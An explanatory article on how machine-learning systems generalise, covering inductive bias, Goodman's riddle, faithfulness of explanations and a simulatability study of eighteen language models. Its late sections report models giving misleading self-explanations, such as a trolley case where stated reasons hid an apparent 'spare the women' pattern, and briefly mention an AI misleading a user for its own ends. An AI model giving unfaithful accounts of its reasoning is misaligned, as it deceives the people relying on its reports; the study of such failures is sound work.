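# Explaining how AI systems generalise from their training cases

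## What does it mean for a system to generalise from training cases?

In machine learning, generalisation means using a finite set of training cases to produce answers on cases outside that set. A spam filter trained on ten thousand labelled emails has to classify the next email, which matches none of them exactly. A system's inductive behaviour is how it gets from its training cases to such answers. The term comes from induction, which in philosophy means inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. People mostly use learning systems on cases that nobody has labelled, so it is useful to know what a system will do with those cases and why. Researchers have studied this through mathematical theory, tests on new inputs, the training examples behind an output, a system's internal computation, simpler models that imitate the system, and language models' answers to questions about their own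 behaviour. These methods often explain different things, and telling those things apart requires a few definitions.

### Learners and trained models

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the standard vocabulary for classification, the most basic type of learning problem. A model is a function *h*: *X* → *Y* that assigns a label from the set *Y* to every possible input in the set *X*, including inputs that nobody has collected. A learning algorithm, or learner, is a function *A* that takes a training sample *S*, a finite list of labelled inputs, and returns a model *A*(*S*). In CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs, the labels are ten classes such as cats, frogs and trucks. A learner takes a list of these labelled photographs and returns a model that assigns a class to any single photograph.

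Many current systems are neural networks, which pass their input through layers of simple arithmetic units. The strengths of the connections between units are adjustable numbers called weights. Each setting of the weights gives one function, so the network's design fixes a large class of functions and training selects one of them. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the error on small batches of training cases. The learner is the whole procedure, and Dorrell, Yuffa and Latham (2023), in *Meta-Learning the Inductive Bias of Simple Neural Circuits*, count even the starting weights and the size of each adjustment as part of it, since changing either can change which functions the network learns easily.

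A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. It can learn from new cases in two ways. The first is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller dataset and changes its weights. The learner then includes all the earlier training, because that training produced the weights from which fine-tuning starts. The second is learning from examples in a prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. A user writes a few worked cases followed by a new one, and the model continues the text. The same fixed network is a trained model relative to its training text and a learner relative to the examples in the prompt, since each list of examples leads to a different way of answering the next case.

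The usual measure of success is the probability that a model mislabels a randomly drawn case, which Sterkenburg and colleagues write as

*L*<sub>D</sub>(*h*) = P[*h*(*X*) ≠ *Y*], with (*X*, *Y*) drawn from *D*.

The standard theory assumes that the training cases and the new cases are all drawn independently from *D*, an unknown probability distribution over labelled inputs. Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution. Inputs from a different source are out-of-distribution, such as hospital scans from a machine that was not represented in the training data. The formula does not measure error on out-of-distribution inputs, so two models can both have zero error under *D* and still disagree on every input that *D* never produces.

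### Why the data leave the answer open

Even without a change of source, training data rarely fix the answers to new cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or odourless, which makes 2³ = 8 possible bowls, and each is either tasty or not, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible functions from bowls to labels. In their version the learner has labels for six bowls. Suppose instead that it has labels for five. Count hot, bright and odourless as the three good qualities. The bowl with none of them was not tasty, and neither were the three bowls with exactly one. The cold bowl that was bright and odourless was tasty. Three bowls remain untried, and 2³ = 8 functions fit everything observed so far:

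| Rule that fits all five labelled bowls | Hot, dull, odourless | Hot, bright, smelly | Hot, bright, odourless |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two good qualities | tasty | tasty | tasty |
| Exactly two good qualities | tasty | tasty | not |
| Bright and odourless | not | not | tasty |
| Bright, odourless and cold | not | not | not |
| Odourless, and hot or bright or both | tasty | not | tasty |
| Bright, and hot or odourless or both | not | tasty | tasty |
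| Odourless, and hot or bright but not both | tasty | not | not |
| Bright, and hot or odourless but not both | not | tasty | not |

Each column contains four "tasty" and four "not", so whatever a learner guesses about an untried bowl, four of the eight functions make the guess right and four make it wrong. Across all three guesses, one function makes all three right, three make two right, three make one right, and one makes none right, which averages to half. Tasting more bowls would shorten the table, but the columns would stay balanced until no bowl was left untried. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

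Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, turned this kind of counting into a general result, one of the no-free-lunch theorems. In the two-label case, every learning algorithm has an expected error of 1/2 on inputs outside its training sample when averaged over all possible ways of labelling the inputs, with equal weight given to each. Cross-validation, the common practice of choosing the learning method that does best on held-out data, therefore does no better on average than "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method that does worst.

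The dispute over the theorem is about its assumption of equal weighting. Critics whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss pointed out that equal weighting describes a universe in which learning is impossible, because an unseen input is equally likely to have either label however many examples one has collected. All learners therefore do equally badly there. Wolpert answered that anyone who relies on a particular algorithm has to show that the real weighting favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that equal weighting needs a justification too, and that Wolpert gave none. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues on more empirical grounds that the learning problems people care about share a good deal of structure, and that neural networks happen to suit that structure.

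The objection does not apply to a weaker result, which needs no weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state that for any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly while another learner does well. If the truth is the fourth rule in the table, a learner that returns the first rule gets all three untried bowls wrong, and a learner that returns the fourth gets them all right. The weaker result is enough for explaining inductive behaviour, because it means that the training data can never be the whole explanation of what a system does with a new case.

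### Inductive bias

Inductive bias supplies the rest. It is whatever makes a learner prefer one function over others that fit the training data equally well. Bias in this sense is a technical notion, much narrower than prejudice or unfairness. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training cases. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) recounts his argument. Mitchell called the set of functions consistent with the data the version space. In the oatmeal case, these are the eight rows of the table, and choosing among them requires bias. A learner could avoid choosing by only storing the training cases, but then it could not generalise to any others.

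Some biases are restrictions on which functions the learner can return. For example, a learner might be limited to rules of the form "tasty if it has all of these good qualities". The only such rule that fits the five labelled bowls is "bright and odourless", so the learner returns it. A learner limited to rules of the form "tasty if it has at least a certain number of good qualities" returns "at least two" from the same data. The two learners label the two untried bowls with exactly two good qualities differently. Other biases are preferences, which rank some of the functions the learner can return above others. Neural networks in practice have both kinds of bias, because their design limits the class of functions and the training method favours some functions in that class over others.

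The bias of a familiar method can sometimes be stated simply. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) gives two examples. Linear regression assumes that the output has a straight-line relationship to the input features, and the nearest-neighbour method assumes that the answer for an input depends only on the training cases closest to it. Lecture notes by Riddle (1998) formally define a learner's bias as any minimal set of assertions about the true function from which, together with the training cases, the learner's answers can be deduced. For the learner with the list of required qualities, the assertion is that the true rule is such a list.

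Nobody has a comparably short assertion for neural networks. Dorrell and colleagues remark that inductive bias has no rigorous definition beyond its role in choosing among explanations that fit about equally well, and whether anyone can write it down for realistic systems is an open research question. In other cases a person chooses the bias openly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald stress that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and an explicit class of candidate functions, and that one can then ask how well the algorithm does relative to that class. This makes part of the bias visible, but it does not show that the class was a good choice.

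### Goodman's problem

A natural proposal is that a good learner chooses the simplest function that fits. The classic difficulty for this proposal is what the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in the mid-twentieth century, called the new riddle of induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry describes a gemologist who has examined many emeralds before some time *t* and found them all green. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*. Every emerald the gemologist has examined is then both green and grue. The evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" to the same degree, but for an emerald first examined after *t*, the first hypothesis predicts green and the second predicts blue.

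Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed as artificial just because its definition mentions a time. He added a second word, "bleen", for things examined before *t* that are blue and things not examined before *t* that are green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green": a thing is green if it is examined before *t* and is grue, or is not examined before *t* and is bleen. The definitions are symmetrical, so the form of the two vocabularies doesn't show which one is natural, and which hypothesis looks simple depends on the words one starts with.

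The trick works for any theory. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, notes that one can always invent a symbol Ξ that stands for all of a theory's assumptions together and then write the theory as Ξ = 0, which looks as simple as possible. Goodman's own solution was that people project "green" rather than "grue" because they have used "green", or words that apply to the same things, in far more of their past generalisations, whether or not those turned out to be right. This describes how people generalise but doesn't show that their practice reflects anything about the world. Scorzato proposes comparing the complexity of theories only in formulations whose basic quantities scientists can plausibly measure directly, with an ordinary margin of error, which rules out Ξ. The proposal may work for scientific theories, though by his own account no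 solution has won wide acceptance in seventy years. Like any solution, it has to add a constraint that doesn't come from the data.

The riddle matters in practice for machine learning because a person who sees one obvious rule in a training set may be wrong about which rule the network has extended. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that people project "green" because they evolved a sense of similarity that helped their ancestors to survive. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out that artificial networks do not share that ancestry, and that some of the features they use to classify images are incomprehensible to humans. Caution is also needed when researchers use simplicity to explain why neural networks generalise well. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that these explanations rely on properties of individual models, such as small weights or short descriptions,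 and that no theorem connects those properties to good generalisation in the way the older theory connected the simplicity of a whole class of functions to it.

### Three things one may want explained

A request to explain how a system generalises can mean at least three things. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant wants to know why the model gave that answer to that input. A regulator who has to approve the model wants to know what rule it follows on inputs outside its training set. The set of answers that one trained model gives on those inputs is its generalisation pattern. A developer about to retrain the model on next year's applications wants to know what the learning procedure would do with other data.

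The oatmeal table shows that answering one of these questions can leave another open. Suppose a trained model labels the hot, bright, odourless bowl as tasty. Four of the eight rules give that label, and those four cover every possible combination of answers for the other two untried bowls. We might correctly explain this one answer by saying that the model detected that the bowl was bright and odourless, which was sufficient for the label. We still wouldn't know whether the model would also accept a bowl that is hot and odourless but dull. Knowing the generalisation pattern means knowing which row of the table the model implements. With eight inputs, we can list all the answers. An image classifier has too many possible inputs to list, so any report of its pattern has to summarise, and the summary can be wrong.

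The row does not show which procedure produced it. The learner with the list of required qualities returns "bright and odourless". So does a nearest-neighbour learner, which copies the label of whichever labelled bowl differs in the fewest qualities. The two untried bowls with a smell or a dull colour are closest to bowls that were not tasty, and the bowl with all three good qualities is closest to the one that was. The two trained models are the same function, so no input could distinguish them. If the cold, bright, odourless bowl had also been labelled not tasty, the nearest-neighbour learner would predict that the bowl with all three good qualities is not tasty. The other learner would still predict that it is tasty, because a bowl with every good quality satisfies any list of required ones.

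Dorrell and colleagues trained a two-layer network and an eight-layer network to classify the same three data points. The two generalised differently, for reasons the researchers describe as non-obvious. They distinguish their aim of describing learning algorithms from earlier work by Li and colleagues that summarised a fixed set of networks, and they recommend that researchers consider both. The gap between a training procedure and any single model it produces is especially wide for neural networks, because running the procedure twice on the same data from different random starting weights can produce models that behave differently on new inputs.

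## What counts as an explanation of a generalisation?

Suppose a bank has trained a neural network to approve or reject loans from a form with thirty yes-or-no questions. The bank asks for an explanation of how the network treats forms outside its training data, and gets four reports. The first is a table of the network's answer to every possible form, which takes 2³⁰ rows, or about 1.07 billion. The second is a printout of all the network's weights. The third is a one-line rule, "approve anyone with a steady job and no missed payments", which matches the network's decisions on 95% of last year's applications. The fourth is a fluent account of how the network weighs each applicant's prospects against the bank's risk, which the writer made up without looking at the network.

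Researchers judge such reports by at least four standards. A report can let people predict what the model will do with inputs that nobody has tried. It can match the steps that the model computes. It can show how the model would have differed if the training data or the learner had been different. And it can be brief, in terms that its audience understands. None of the bank's reports meets all four:

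| Report | Predicts answers to new forms | Matches the model's steps | Shows the effect of other data or another learner | Brief and understandable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of all answers | yes | no | no | no |
| Printout of the weights | yes, if someone does the arithmetic | yes | no | no |
| One-line rule | for 95% of forms like last year's | unknown | no | yes |
| Invented story | no | no | no | yes |

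The table of answers is perfectly accurate, but somebody has to run the network on every form to fill it in, so it only records answers the bank has already observed. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, add that nobody can verify explanations by sampling unless the explanations compress the inputs in some way. The table gives each form its own row, so no two forms share an explanation, and a sample cannot show whether forms with the same explanation get the same answer.

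The printout fails for a different reason. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) discuss a similar report for a single input, a full record of the network's arithmetic from input to output. Such a record is available for every network and amounts to a formal proof that the input gives that output, but they consider it a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Following the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, they link understanding to compression: we understand some observations if we can reproduce or predict them from something shorter. Not every compression helps us understand, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. The right length also depends on the audience. A regulator who has to guarantee a model's behaviour needs more precision than an engineer who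 only wants to steer it, and both need the explanation in concepts they have or can learn.

A loan officer could use the one-line rule, but the 95% figure applies only to last year's applicants. Suppose 5% of them were self-employed, and the rule is wrong about all of those and right about everyone else. If 40% of next year's applicants are self-employed, the rule will be right only 60% of the time. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an animal recogniser, for which an explanation that ignores marsupials might be good enough in North America but not in Australia. This is a serious problem for reports on inductive behaviour, because people most want to know about inputs that differ from the ones they have already tested.

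None of the four reports would help a developer who is about to retrain the network. A helpful report would contain claims such as "the network rejects people without steady jobs because most of the defaults in its training data came from them, and a network trained without those cases would accept many of them". The bank could test this by retraining. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that research on the internals of networks has generally described which mechanisms trained networks contain, and that much remains to be explained about how and why those mechanisms form. A regulator who only wants to know how the model generalises doesn't need this kind of explanation, but anyone who asks why it generalises that way, and not in another way that fits the same data, does.

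### Plausibility and faithfulness

The invented story could do the most harm of the four if it is well written. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Earlier work had often confused the two. For instance, developers can train a separate component on human-written explanations and use it to generate an explanation for each of the model's decisions. These explanations will probably be plausible, because they resemble what people write, but they may not match how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that is convincing but wrong about the model. They suggest this may be the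 worst case, since the judge could act on reasons that played no part in the prediction. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, likewise warn that false but convincing explanations give people unsupported confidence in AI.

An explanation can help its users even when it is false. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the correct answers more often and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model chose its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against asking people to rate faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an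 explanation matched the model would already understand the model. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer and calls pursuing it an ethical issue.

Faithfulness is difficult to test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests of their time:

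- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

Researchers mostly used these assumptions to show by counterexample that a method was not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive, because an explanation is an approximation and will always be wrong about some input. They propose asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or region of inputs. By this standard, the bank's rule might be acceptable if the bank knows which applicants the rule gets wrong.

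### Behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness

The first of those assumptions does not always hold. Two of the trained models in the oatmeal example agree on all eight bowls, but one checks whether a bowl is bright and odourless, and the other finds the most similar bowl in its memory. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives evidence from thirty recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. The researchers trained them to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, and all thirty reached 100% accuracy. To find which internal units carried this information, the researchers replaced the values of a group of units with those produced by a different input, and checked whether the output changed to match that input. The smallest group that passed this test more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

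Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it implies the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness, also known as mechanistic faithfulness, to the extent that its steps match the model's steps. This means that the intermediate values it implies at each layer should closely match those in the model, for inputs from a given distribution.

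An explanation can score perfectly on measures of behavioural faithfulness without identifying what a classifier responds to. Dasgupta and colleagues use two such measures, consistency and sufficiency. They imagine a classifier that labels photographs by habitat, with "contains a zebra" as the explanation for the label "savannah". Consistency is the probability that images with the same explanation get the same label. Sufficiency is the probability that any other image with a zebra is also labelled "savannah", even if its own explanation is different. If the classifier ignores zebras and responds to dry grass, but every zebra in the photographs is standing on dry grass, the explanation still gets a perfect score on both measures.

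An explanation can be mechanistically faithful only if the model contains something for it to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that a network that generalises does contain this. They call it the ur-explanation, the idealised explanation of the model's behaviour in terms of its learned internal structures. They think that it is unique and that researchers should try to extract it. They adapt the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, according to which the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not roughly true. They argue that it would be a miracle if a network predicted new cases extraordinarily well but its internal representations corresponded to nothing in the world. In their view, it would also be a miracle if a researcher's explanation correctly predicted the network's internal values layer by layer but was far from the ur-explanation.

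Experiments on very small networks count against the idea that a network's behaviour has only one valid explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in more than one way. For example, "at least one, and not both" gives the same outputs as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", but through different intermediate steps. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms, and both aligned perfectly with the network's internal states, even under interventions on those states. Each algorithm also aligned with several different parts of the network. When the researchers instead searched for circuits, which are parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on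 their own, they found many that did so perfectly, each with several valid interpretations.

This weakens the second use of the no-miracles argument. If incompatible explanations can all pass the strictest available test, it takes no miracle for a wrong explanation to pass. The networks were tiny, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that the problem continues in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, where a search procedure found circuits that had different parts but were functionally interchangeable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can accommodate this finding more easily than the one on tiny networks, because a single mechanism with redundant parts would also produce it.

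### Is successful prediction enough?

Philosophers call people who ask only for successful prediction instrumentalists. Realists want the true mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defends a pragmatic position close to instrumentalism, on which an explanation is a simpler model that answers chosen questions about the original. One first chooses a distribution μ of questions, a class of admissible explanations, and a measure *d* of the error in an answer. The quality of an explanation *e* is then its expected error,

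*L*<sub>μ</sub>(*e*) = E[*d*(*q*(*M*), *S*<sub>e</sub>(*q*))], with *q* drawn from μ,

where *q*(*M*) is the true answer to question *q* about the model *M*, and *S*<sub>e</sub>(*q*) is the answer that follows from the explanation. People have different questions, so no single explanation of a network is correct for everyone. But once someone has fixed the questions, the admissible explanations and the measure of error, it is an objective matter which explanation has the lowest error.

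The main advantage of instrumentalism is that it requires no claims beyond the evidence. If two algorithms fit every test anyone can run on the XOR network, nobody can find out which is the true one, and a user who wants predictions can pick either. The realist can reply that people only ever run a finite number of tests, and explanations that fit all of them may differ elsewhere. This is the problem of the untried oatmeal bowls, applied to explanations instead of rules. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a model has too many possible inputs for a purely behavioural account to cover, so the account either leaves out large regions or averages over them, and is likely to be insufficient out of distribution. In their example, an AI recommends a stock. Its record of good advice is some reason to buy, but a user would also like to know the AI's reasons, especially if it might be misleading the user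 for its own ends.

Instrumentalists can reply that knowledge of mechanisms also comes from finite tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define their own standard relative to a distribution of inputs, so an explanation could match every step on that distribution and still fail outside it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that circuits often fail to generalise. It is therefore an empirical question whether knowing a mechanism gives better predictions on new inputs.

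I think the realist has a better case when people want to change a model. The two oatmeal models give the same answers to all eight bowls, so an instrumentalist who only wants to predict those answers has no reason to distinguish them. But if we delete the one tasty bowl from the nearest-neighbour model's memory, it will label every bowl as not tasty. The other model has no stored bowls to delete. An instrumentalist can add questions about interventions to μ, but then needs an explanation that gets the relevant steps right. Both sides then need much the same evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that realists, who want to recover the true algorithm, need evidence that singles it out.

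Usefulness also needs checking against a baseline. The dead salmon in the paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in emotional situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that appeared related to the emotions. Similarly, several common methods for explaining networks give plausible results on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends running the same method on a randomised copy of the network and reporting how much better it does on the real one.

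### Behaviour with no short description

A more sceptical objection is that some behaviour may have no explanation shorter than the behaviour itself. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post, makes a version of this objection based on computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if nobody can work out its future without going through all the intermediate steps. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in millions of years without simulating every moment in between, but ecologists usually can't do this for an ecosystem. The post argues that advanced AI systems will plausibly be more like ecosystems, so the most efficient way to predict what one will do in an environment is to run it there.

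A commenter agreed about detailed predictions but argued that less detailed ones are still possible. Nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, without running it, but someone who roughly understood how it worked could predict that it would win. The post's author accepts this but expects such predictions to be limited in scope. The post's argument relies on an analogy with biology and concerns agents that interact with an environment over time, so it carries less weight against explaining a classifier that gives one answer per input. It still gives a reason to doubt that anyone will fully predict what a complex agent will do.

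The objection also has a mathematical version, which concerns length instead of running time. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) contains a theorem that any explanation with lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model must have some error. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) gives a related bound for a model that exactly reproduces the true distribution of outputs. The complexity of that distribution sets a minimum length for any complete and faithful explanation of the model.

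These results still leave room for short explanations that are exact or nearly so. A network with billions of weights might compute a function that also has a very short program, as the smaller recurrent networks that tracked odd and even did. We therefore can't infer the length of the shortest exact explanation from the number of weights, and no general procedure can calculate it. If the shortest exact description of the bank's network is long, every one-line rule will be wrong about some applicants, but under the theorem that could mean one applicant in twenty or one in a million.

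An explanation might also be short but impossible for people to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the possibility that a network relies on "alien concepts", which nobody could translate into human terms. They use the term "Explanatory Optimism" for the view that such concepts are rare or unimportant. They don't argue that this view is true, but they say that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks through their internal computations, is intractable unless it is.

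### Faithful to the model, false about the world

Scientists often explain a model to learn about whatever it was trained on. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference needs evidence from outside the model, even if the model predicts perfectly and the explanation is perfectly faithful. One of their cases is DeGrave and colleagues' study of networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, but explanations of their predictions pointed partly to the edges of the image and to the markers that label the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed that the markers mattered by swapping them between images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different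 sources, so the markers happened to predict the diagnosis. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

The report about the markers was a good explanation of how the networks generalised, even though it was wrong as an account of the disease. It was faithful, and it gave a reason to expect trouble at hospitals whose images came from elsewhere. A radiologist asked to choose the most plausible explanation would probably have chosen one that mentioned only the lungs.

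Testing at more hospitals would not always reveal the problem. Oh and Jin suppose that patients with the disease lie in a slightly different position from healthy patients in every testable population. A model that detects position and one that detects the disease would then make identical predictions on all the available data. A sick patient lying in a healthy patient's position would distinguish the two models, but by assumption no testable population includes one. Researchers would have to create such a case, for instance by altering an image, which requires already knowing which alteration adds the disease. Even a model that gave the correct answer for every possible input could reach its answers by steps that correspond to nothing in the world.

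These cases also count against the first use of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's no-miracles argument. A network can predict well because it uses something that reliably accompanies the disease, so its success is no miracle but doesn't show that it represents the disease. Oh and Jin conclude that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest a hypothesis about how the world works, as long as scientists can support it with independent theory or experiments. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also hold that establishing what models' mechanisms reveal about the world requires evidence from outside the study of models.

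## How can two systems be compared for how explainable their generalisation is?

Of the four standards for a report, the easiest to quantify is whether it helps people predict what a model will do. In a simulatability test, an observer (a person or another model) receives a report about a model and tries to predict the model's answers to other inputs. Researchers can run the same test on two systems and compare the scores, although the scores also depend on the observer and the choice of inputs.

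### How the test works

Suppose a language model reads a description of a patient, predicts heart disease and explains its prediction. A typical test then goes as follows:

1. Researchers choose a counterfactual input, such as a patient with the same description but a different age.
2. The observer sees the original description, the model's answer to it and the counterfactual description, and predicts the model's answer to the counterfactual.
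3. The observer predicts again, this time with the model's explanation as well.
4. The model answers the counterfactual input, and the researchers check both predictions.

Repeating this over many inputs gives two accuracies, one without the explanation and one with it. The observer has to predict the model's answer even where the model is wrong, so medical knowledge alone is not enough. The explanation doesn't have to come from the model, and researchers have run the same kind of test on tools that inspect a network's internals. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses it to compare statements of how much each part of the input mattered with reasons that the model writes in its own words.

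In a carelessly designed test, observers can succeed without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, added several controls. They never tested people on the inputs that were explained, because many explanations state the model's output. They chose inputs so that the model was right half the time, so an observer who always gave the true answer would score 50%. In their counterfactual test, the model gave its original answer to half of the altered inputs, so an observer who always repeated that answer would also score 50%. Observers had to make a prediction for every input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which adapted the test to language models, instead lets observers declare an input "unsimulatable" if they can't infer the model's answer from the explanation. It scores explanations for precision, which is whether the inferred answers match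 the model's, and separately for generality. It doesn't measure how well observers predict the model without the explanation, so high precision may only mean that the model was easy to predict.

### Three measures

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, combine the two accuracies into a measure called normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (*Acc*<sub>with</sub> − *Acc*<sub>without</sub>) / (1 − *Acc*<sub>without</sub>)

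The numerator is the raw gain in accuracy. The denominator is the observer's error rate without the report, which is the largest possible gain. An NSG of 1 means the observer makes no errors with the report, 0 means the report makes no difference to accuracy, and a negative value means the report makes the observer's predictions less accurate.

Suppose an observer predicts two models, A and B, with these results:

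| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the report | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy with the report | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Raw gain | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| NSG | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The report reduces the errors in every 100 predictions from 20 to 14 for model A and from 40 to 28 for model B. Both reductions are 30%, so the models tie on NSG. Model B has twice the raw gain, but model A is easier to predict with or without the report.

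Someone who has to rely on one of these models would care most about accuracy with the report, because it measures how often they would be right about what the model does. The raw gain measures how many more predictions people get right by reading the report, which helps in deciding whether reading it is worth the time. NSG measures what fraction of the possible improvement the report achieves, so it doesn't penalise a report because its model was already easy to predict.

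NSG counts only the net change in errors, so the six fewer errors on model A could mean that the report corrected ten and caused four new ones. It is also unstable for very predictable models. An improvement in accuracy from 98% to 99% gives an NSG of 0.5, but one more mistake in a hundred would reduce it to 0. NSG is undefined for the most predictable models, which the observer always predicts correctly without a report.

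### A comparison of eighteen language models

Mayne and colleagues ran the test in January 2026 on 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. In each of six datasets, the model read a short description of a person and predicted one fact: whether the person had heart disease, had diabetes, had a recurrence of breast cancer, left their employer, earned more than $50,000, or opened a term deposit at their bank. In the seventh, Moral Machines, the model chose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill.

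Earlier studies often created counterfactuals by inserting random words or changing one attribute at a time. This can produce impossible people, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. For the six datasets about people, Mayne and colleagues instead used other entries from the same dataset that differed from the original in one or two attributes. They took 1,000 pairs of inputs from each of the seven datasets, for a total of 7,000 counterfactuals, and used five language models as observers.

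On average, the explanations helped the observers to predict each of the 18 models. The raw gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. As in the worked example, the ranking depended on the measure. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro tied on NSG at 28.4%, but Gemini had the larger raw gain and Claude was easier to predict. Gemini 3 Flash was the easiest model to predict, with or without explanations, but came tenth on NSG. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, came first on NSG and ninth on accuracy with explanations. Many of these differences are within the margin of error. NSG rose steadily with size among the Qwen models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones.

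The averages combine tasks with very different results. NSG was 43% on the diabetes data but only 6% on Moral Machines. On Moral Machines, explanations from all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made the observers' predictions worse, and Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30%.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. About 6% to 9% of the proprietary models' explanations were highly misleading, compared with 15% for the smallest Qwen model. These figures may overstate how often explanations mislead, because they include cases in which the observers would have been wrong without the explanation.

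One of the highly misleading explanations came from a trolley problem. A car could continue into a barrier and kill the four men riding in it, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue, and both emphasised in their explanations that the car should not actively swerve into people. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill four women and swerving would kill four men, both models chose to swerve. An observer who believed the explanations would have predicted that the models would continue again. Both answers fit the rule "spare the women", which neither model mentioned in its explanation. Since each model answered each version only once, the case doesn't establish that either model follows this rule consistently.

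Random variation in a model's answers to the same question limits how well anyone can predict them. The researchers estimated this limit for two models by asking each the same questions repeatedly. An observer who always predicted the model's most common answer would reach an NSG of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual figures were 36% and 35%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

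### Does the gain come from the model's own explanation?

An explanation could help an observer without revealing anything specific to the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an entry-level saleswoman with a low salary, who had recently joined a company, would soon leave. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as its main reason, while Claude emphasised that her salary and position were low for her age and education. In the counterfactual, she had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other's.

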